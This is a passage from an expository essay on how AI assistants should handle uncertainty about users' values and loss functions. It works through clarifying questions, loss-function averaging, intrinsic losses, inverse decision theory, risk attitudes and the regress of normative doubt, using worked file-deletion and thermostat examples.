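All these methods change how a model scores answers it has already written. A model could also ask the user what she meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but rarely ask for clarification, so failing to notice the ambiguity is only part of the problem. The paper tested models on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that includes 575 ambiguous ones, which break down into 2,460 more specific questions. It measured how well models answered the ambiguous and the specific versions, and separately had them judge whether each question was ambiguous.

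*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tests models on six kinds of simulated users, including users who are vague, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to explain. The ambiguities cover goals and values as well as the meanings of words. Most models scored above 70 per cent overall, but as a conversation went on they increasingly answered when they should have asked a clarifying question, especially the smaller models. Models trained to reason at length were not consistently better.

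The Borda result suggests one reason training on comparisons might produce this habit. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who type a certain request mean one thing and 30 per cent mean another. A direct answer to the more common meaning is worth 10 to the first group and 0 to the second, while a short question followed by the right answer is worth 8 to everyone. Asking is better on average, by 8 to 7. But 70 per cent of raters will prefer the direct answer, so the reward model will score it higher and the chatbot will learn to guess. Asking loses, as archiving did, because it is everyone's acceptable second choice. Raters who see only the next reply have even less reason to choose the question, because its benefit comes a turn later.

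A model can be right to ask few clarifying questions, because they take up the user's time, and a chatbot can answer both readings of many factual questions in two sentences. Counting how often models ask about ambiguous requests ignores how a wrong guess would affect the user, so a test of whether they ask when they should would also need to vary that effect.

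## Who chooses the loss function when designers doubt their own values?

Whether a chatbot should ask before it answers depends on how much a wrong guess would matter, which the loss function expresses as a number. An AI can learn a good deal about what a user wants from evidence about her, but that evidence doesn't determine the whole loss function. Designers have to decide the rest, and they may not trust their own answers.

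### Where values enter the rule

The assistant in the files example deletes the files partly because of four choices its designer made. A small change to any one of those choices would make it archive the files instead.

| Choice | Setting so far | The assistant archives once |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on errors | Deleting keepsakes is 7.3 times as bad as needlessly archiving junk | it is more than 9 times as bad |
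| Common unit | Utilities count equally under both hypotheses | keepsakes utilities count for more than 1.23 times as much |
| Degree of caution | No weight on the worst 10 per cent | that weight is above 2.2 per cent |
| Whose preferences count | Only the owner's | her brother, who treasures the files, counts for more than 2.3 per cent as much as she does |

How much the owner would mind losing her photographs is a fact about her, though it is hard to observe. Whether the assistant should be more cautious than she is, or should consider her brother at all, is a question about values, and nobody can answer it from a record of her behaviour. Facts and values aren't fully separate here, because the 0.9 probability of junk also depends on an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want.

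### Probabilities over loss functions

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* mentions two options, both from the statistician Christian Robert, for someone who can't say what the loss function should be. An *intrinsic loss* comes from the statistical model itself, while a *random loss* treats the loss function as another unknown.

Suppose the designer gives loss function L_k the probability w_k, and these probabilities don't depend on which value hypothesis is true. The expected loss of action a is then

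$$\sum_k w_k \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\,L_k(a,\theta) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\,\bar L(a,\theta), \qquad \bar L(a,\theta) = \sum_k w_k L_k(a,\theta)$$

An AI built by a designer unsure of the right loss behaves exactly like one whose designer was certain of the average loss, L̄. As in the averaging theorem, the proof only swaps the order of two sums. If the right loss depends on the hypothesis, perhaps because squared regret suits an owner with keepsakes better than one without, the doubt still reduces to one loss, but the weights in the average differ between hypotheses.

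*Uncertainty in Loss Functions* (Lawrence, 2018) shows the same collapse in curve fitting. Lawrence multiplies the loss at each data point by a random positive weight, and the expected loss depends only on the average weights. He then chooses a distribution for the weights that balances low expected loss against high entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In his simplest case, a point with loss L gets an average weight of 1/(g + hL), where g and h are positive constants, so points that fit worse get less weight. When he fits a curve to winning paces in the Olympic marathon, this formula reduces the influence of the 1904 race, which was badly organised and very slow.

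That is sensible for an outlier in old data, but it would be a terrible way to weigh harm. With g and h both set to 1, deleting keepsakes (a regret of 46) would count as a loss of 0.98, while needlessly archiving junk (a regret of 6) would count as 0.86. No harm could count for more than 1, so doubt about the loss function can make an AI more reckless.

It can also make an AI much more cautious. Suppose the designer is 95 per cent sure that the assistant should maximise expected utility, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it should maximise CVaR, the average over the worst 10 per cent. (CVaR is not a loss averaged over the posterior, but the two scores can be averaged in the same way.) Deletion scores 5 on expected utility and −40 on CVaR, while archiving scores 4 on both. Then

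- deletion gets 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × (−40) = 2.75;
- archiving gets 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 4 = 4.

The assistant archives. The designer has in effect adopted BROIL with λ at 0.95, even though they think BROIL is probably wrong.

The small doubt changes the choice because the gap between the two actions is much larger under CVaR, which favours archiving by 44 units, than under expected utility, which favours deletion by 1. Adding the scores assumes that a unit matters equally on both scales, which is the problem of the common unit again, this time between decision rules. If the designer instead rescales the scores so that both rules have the same range over the three actions, the assistant archives only when the doubt exceeds about 19 per cent, rather than 2.2 per cent, so at 5 per cent it deletes.

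With other mixtures, the choice depends on the unit of utility, which is even more arbitrary. Suppose the designer gives ordinary regret a probability of 0.9 and squared regret 0.1. The average losses are 25.3 for deletion, 8.3 for archiving and 17.1 for leaving the files, so the assistant archives. If the designer then measures every utility in a unit 20 times as large, the regrets shrink by a factor of 20 but their squares shrink by a factor of 400, and the assistant deletes instead. Under either loss alone, changing the unit would not change the choice.

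The collapse also assumes that nobody will learn more about which loss is right. Taking the raw scores at face value, a designer who could find out first would get 5 if the answer was expected utility and 4 if it was CVaR. The average is 4.95, which is 0.95 more than archiving now. At 5 units an hour, the answer is worth about 11 minutes of someone's time for a single folder. But an answer about how to weigh errors applies to every folder on the disk, whereas asking about one folder may reveal nothing about the next.

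### Losses that need no stated preferences

Robert (2006), in *Bayesian Statistics*, defines an intrinsic loss as a distance between two sets of predictions. If f(x | θ) is the probability of data x when θ is true, the loss from estimating θ as δ is

$$L(\theta,\delta) = d\big(f(\cdot \mid \theta),\, f(\cdot \mid \delta)\big)$$

where d is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. The attraction for statisticians is that the answer doesn't depend on how they label the unknown. An ordinary squared-error loss gives different answers depending on whether they estimate a variance or its square root, and an intrinsic loss does not.

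Bernardo's *Integrated objective Bayesian estimation and hypothesis testing* proposes a measure called the intrinsic discrepancy. It combines this measure with reference priors, which are meant to let the data dominate, in a single method for estimating quantities and testing hypotheses. Robert and Rousseau object to his repeated use of infimums, which are roughly smallest possible values, to define losses. For hypotheses that cover many cases, they would rather compare the posterior expected losses under both models.

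Someone still has to choose the distance. Robert gives two examples, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Hellinger distance. For a normal distribution with mean θ and a standard deviation of 1, they come to

$$\tfrac12(\delta-\theta)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-e^{-(\delta-\theta)^2/8}$$

If the posterior is also normal, the AI chooses its mean under both losses. The choices differ in the heated flat, where the AI thinks the occupant prefers 18 degrees with probability 0.6 and 26 with probability 0.4. Suppose the occupant's own settings vary around her preferred temperature with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The first loss is then half the squared error, so the AI sets the thermostat to the mean, 21.2. The second loss is almost the same for all large errors, so the AI chooses 18, the more probable preference.

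A worse problem arises when the assistant is uncertain about what someone wants. In the reminders example, the owner dismisses a reminder with probability 0.75 if the files are junk and 0.25 if they are keepsakes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these predictions is about 0.55 in both directions. Mistaking keepsakes for junk therefore incurs the same loss as mistaking junk for keepsakes, so the assistant acts on the MAP estimate, which ignores the stakes.

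An intrinsic loss puts no distance between two accounts that predict the same behaviour. It therefore assigns zero loss to confusing the perverse owner of keepsakes with the sensible owner of junk, though deletion is worth −40 to the first and 10 to the second. Such a loss is useful for summarising the evidence about a quantity, but it leaves out what matters to the person the decision affects.

### Acting only where the acceptable losses agree

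A designer could also list the loss functions that seem acceptable, without weighting them, and let the AI act alone only when they all recommend the same action. This requires neither probabilities for the loss functions nor a common unit for comparing them.

In the files example, expected utility and CVaR rank deleting and archiving differently, so the assistant can't choose between those two actions. It can rule out leaving the files where they are, since archiving scores higher on both measures.

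The method is more useful when the designer doubts only one number. Suppose the assistant may only delete or archive, and the designer thinks deleting keepsakes is between 5 and 20 times as bad as archiving junk. If it is 5 times as bad, the assistant should delete a folder when the probability that it holds keepsakes is below 1/6 (about 0.17). If it is 20 times as bad, the probability must be below 1/21 (about 0.05). The assistant therefore deletes folders with a probability below 0.05, archives those above 0.17 and asks about the rest. If a disk has 1,000 folders with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it asks about 119 of them.

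If the designer widens the range to between 1 and 1,000 times, the assistant asks about 499 folders. One extreme entry on the list is enough to cause this, however little anyone believes it, so instead of deciding how to weigh the losses, the designer has to decide which ones to admit. While the owner is asleep, the assistant still has to do something with the folders in the middle, and leaving them alone is an option that every acceptable loss ranks below archiving.

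### Learning the loss from people's decisions

Perhaps designers could avoid choosing a loss function by observing how people trade off errors. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out when this is possible. They study a person who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions without being sure which answer is right, and try to recover her loss function from her choices. This approach, called inverse decision theory, began in medicine.

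"Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning" proves that a person's values are easier to infer from her decisions when she is uncertain about the facts. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, so that decision reveals nothing about anyone's values. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, different people may make different decisions, depending on how they weigh public health against freedom of movement.

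With two possible truths and two possible decisions, the whole loss function comes down to one number,

$$c = \frac{\text{extra loss from a wrong "yes"}}{\text{extra loss from a wrong "yes"} + \text{extra loss from a wrong "no"}}$$

A person who minimises expected loss says yes whenever the probability that yes is right is at least the threshold c. Suppose the owner is clearing out folders herself and can't remember which ones hold photographs she would want, and "yes" means archiving a folder. Archiving junk loses 6 units and deleting keepsakes loses 44, so c is 6/50 = 0.12, the threshold used throughout the files example. An observer who knows the probability for each folder can find c from the probability at which she switches from deleting to archiving.

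The observer's estimate can be out by more than ε only if none of her decisions fell within ε of the threshold on one side or the other. Let p_c be the density of decisions near the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the truth after

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. If close calls are a tenth as common, the observer needs 1,845. When every case is obvious, p_c is zero and no number of decisions will do. They also prove that no other method can improve on these figures by more than a constant factor.

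Uncertainty also helps when people decide badly, as they often do. Laidlaw and Russell's running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, the same number of decisions is still enough. Otherwise, the observer must also work that out, which requires a further technical condition and many more decisions, because the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

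The observer needs to know what information the owner uses. Suppose she looks only at a folder's name. Folders called "misc" hold keepsakes 20 per cent of the time, so she archives them all. An observer who thinks she also checks the dates, and who knows that old "misc" folders hold keepsakes only 5 per cent of the time, will conclude that her threshold for archiving is at most 0.05 and greatly overestimate how much she worries about losing photographs.

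The same method can reveal values that people might not want copied. An observer could estimate c separately for patients with and without insurance to find out whether a doctor weighs errors differently for the two groups. A designer who found a difference would have to decide whether to reproduce it, and the data would not help with that.

Laidlaw and Russell proved their results as theorems and didn't test them on real decisions. They assume that the observer knows how the evidence relates to the truth, which they admit is rare, and that the person minimises expected loss. Because of the second assumption, the method can't settle the designer's doubt about caution. Suppose the owner's stakes are 44 and 6, but she gives equal weight to the average and the worst 10 per cent. She will delete a folder only if the probability that it contains keepsakes is below about 0.022. An observer who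 assumes that she minimises expected loss will fit her choices perfectly and infer that she regards deleting keepsakes as 45 times as bad as archiving junk, when the true ratio is 7.3. To separate her caution from her stakes, the observer would need to see her make a different kind of choice.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Even if designers could measure each person's caution, they would still have to decide whether an AI should copy it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of papers funded by OpenAI, compares two designs for AI agents that act with little supervision. A *proxy agent* represents its user and takes risks as the user would. Developers set or tightly limit an *off-the-shelf tool*'s attitude to risk, though users may be able to choose among several tools.

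The choice depends partly on why people care about risk. A financial adviser might secretly gamble a cautious client's savings and win. If the client was cautious only as a way of getting money, she has lost nothing. If she minds having her savings gambled at all, the adviser has harmed her even though she is richer. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that treating caution as only a means suits tools, and that treating the gamble itself as a harm suits proxies.

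Copying users' attitudes to risk would usually mean abandoning expected utility, at least as a description of their choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which between 56 and 81 per cent of participants were averse to risk, depending on the conditions, and only 13 to 29 per cent were neutral. But measured risk aversion varies with the method and the size of the stakes, and the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore distrust models fitted to hypothetical gambles and find people's own descriptions of their general attitude to risk more reliable, though coarser. A coarse description is enough in the case of the files, because the assistant should archive them for anyone who puts even 3 per cent of the weight on the worst cases.

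Caution can also give the same person reasons for opposite choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's illustration in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, with maximum losses of 14 and 44 per cent respectively. Dread of a bad year would lead someone to choose the conservative portfolio, but the same person could also dread being poor in old age, which might lead her to choose the aggressive one.

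Many people would refuse a single coin toss that pays $1,000 or costs $750, but would accept a hundred of them because they would probably gain overall. An AI makes the same kind of decision far more often than a person does, so Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that caution may make less sense for an AI. This argument works only when the gains and losses fall on the same person. If an assistant clears one folder for each of 1,000 owners and a tenth of the folders hold keepsakes, about 100 people lose something they treasured, and they are not compensated by the other 900 having tidier disks.

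When a developer knows nothing about a user, Buchak's proposed default is the *Risk Principle*, which is to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless one knows otherwise. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and make everyone late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

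Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but overlooks the harm of denying them gains. An investor whose adviser was too cautious also has grounds for complaint. Treating losses as more important is already risk-averse, so the choice of default depends on the developer's own attitude to risk. In the files example, a developer who serves a population in which 95 per cent of owners judge by expected utility and 5 per cent by CVaR faces the same calculation as the designer who doubts their own values, 2.75 against 4, and has the same problem with units.

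Users cannot always make the final choice either, because other people may bear the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that adopts its passenger's strong aversion to being late, so it speeds and endangers everyone else on the road. They favour limits on the attitudes an AI can adopt, and note that a developer who sets those limits takes on part of the responsibility for what the AI does.

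### Caution written in prose

Developers also set limits in writing. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe in ordinary language how a model should behave. Any such guidance about caution is a partial choice of loss function, but it often leaves out the number that matters. Three instructions a developer might write illustrate this omission.

Archiving the files instead of deleting them lowers the expected utility from 5 to 4 and the standard deviation from 15 to 0. The instruction to "accept a somewhat worse average result in return for less variance" favours archiving if "somewhat worse" covers that drop in expected utility.

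In its simplest form, the rule "avoid irreversible actions" subtracts a fixed penalty r from the value of any action that can't be undone. If q is the probability that the files are keepsakes, the assistant then deletes them only if 10 − 50q − r is greater than 4, that is, only if q is below (6 − r)/50. A penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.12 to 0.10, and a penalty of 5 lowers it to 0.02. At 6 or more, the assistant never deletes anything, even files it knows are junk. If the assistant already plans for what it may learn later, the penalty counts some of the harm twice.

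The policy "ask if you are less than 95 per cent sure" is right for someone whose loss is 1 for any mistake and 0.05 for any question. An assistant following it would ask about a folder of duplicates when it is 90 per cent sure they are junk, but would delete someone's only photographs without asking when it is 96 per cent sure.

A person reading these instructions would fill in the gaps with common sense, and a language model may do the same. In that case, the loss function comes partly from the model's training, where nobody stated or checked it.

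### Doubt about how to handle doubt

The designer who was 95 per cent sure of expected utility has now seen several ways to handle the other 5 per cent. Adding the raw scores favours archiving. Giving both rules the same range favours deletion, as does following whichever rule is more probable. Waiting for agreement leads the assistant to ask. To choose among these methods, the designer needs another rule, and may be unsure about that one too. The title of a 2014 article by Andrew Sepielli puts the difficulty well: *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do…*

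The regress does not always prevent a decision, because the levels can converge. Suppose the designer considers two ways to combine the two scores for deletion, 5 and −40. One is the 95-to-5 average, which gives 2.75. The other is halfway between that average and the lower score, which gives about −18.6. If the designer is 95% confident in the first method and 5% in the second, applying both methods again to the new scores gives about 1.7 and −8.5. Each round cuts the gap between the scores by a little more than half, and both approach 0.71. Archiving scores 4 in every round, so the designer can archive without reaching a final rule.

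In *Fixed-Point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty*, Philip Trammell proves that, under certain conditions, such a hierarchy of doubts settles on a definite value for each action. One condition is that the scores measure how much better one action is than another, rather than merely ranking them. In the example, convergence also requires each method to give some weight to both scores. If the designer hesitates between trusting only the higher score and trusting only the lower one, every level returns 5 and −40, so the scores never converge.

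Demski has suggested that an AI could keep learning at every level. It would learn what people want from their feedback, learn how to interpret that feedback from further feedback on its interpretations, and so on without end, treating no level as certainly correct. It couldn't collect separate evidence for infinitely many levels, so it would have to apply lessons from one level to others. A correction would then teach it that a particular hypothesis was wrong and also which kinds of hypothesis tend to be wrong.

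This approach relies on people giving good feedback on increasingly abstract questions. Someone who knows at once that her photographs shouldn't have been deleted may have no useful opinion on how an AI should revise its method for interpreting complaints. She may not need one if the AI does well enough with a roughly right idea of how to be helpful at the lower levels. Before the AI receives any feedback, the designers also have to give it a prior over all the levels and a way to apply what it learns at one level to the others. If that prior gives no weight to her brother, the assistant won't learn to ask him, whatever feedback the owner gives.
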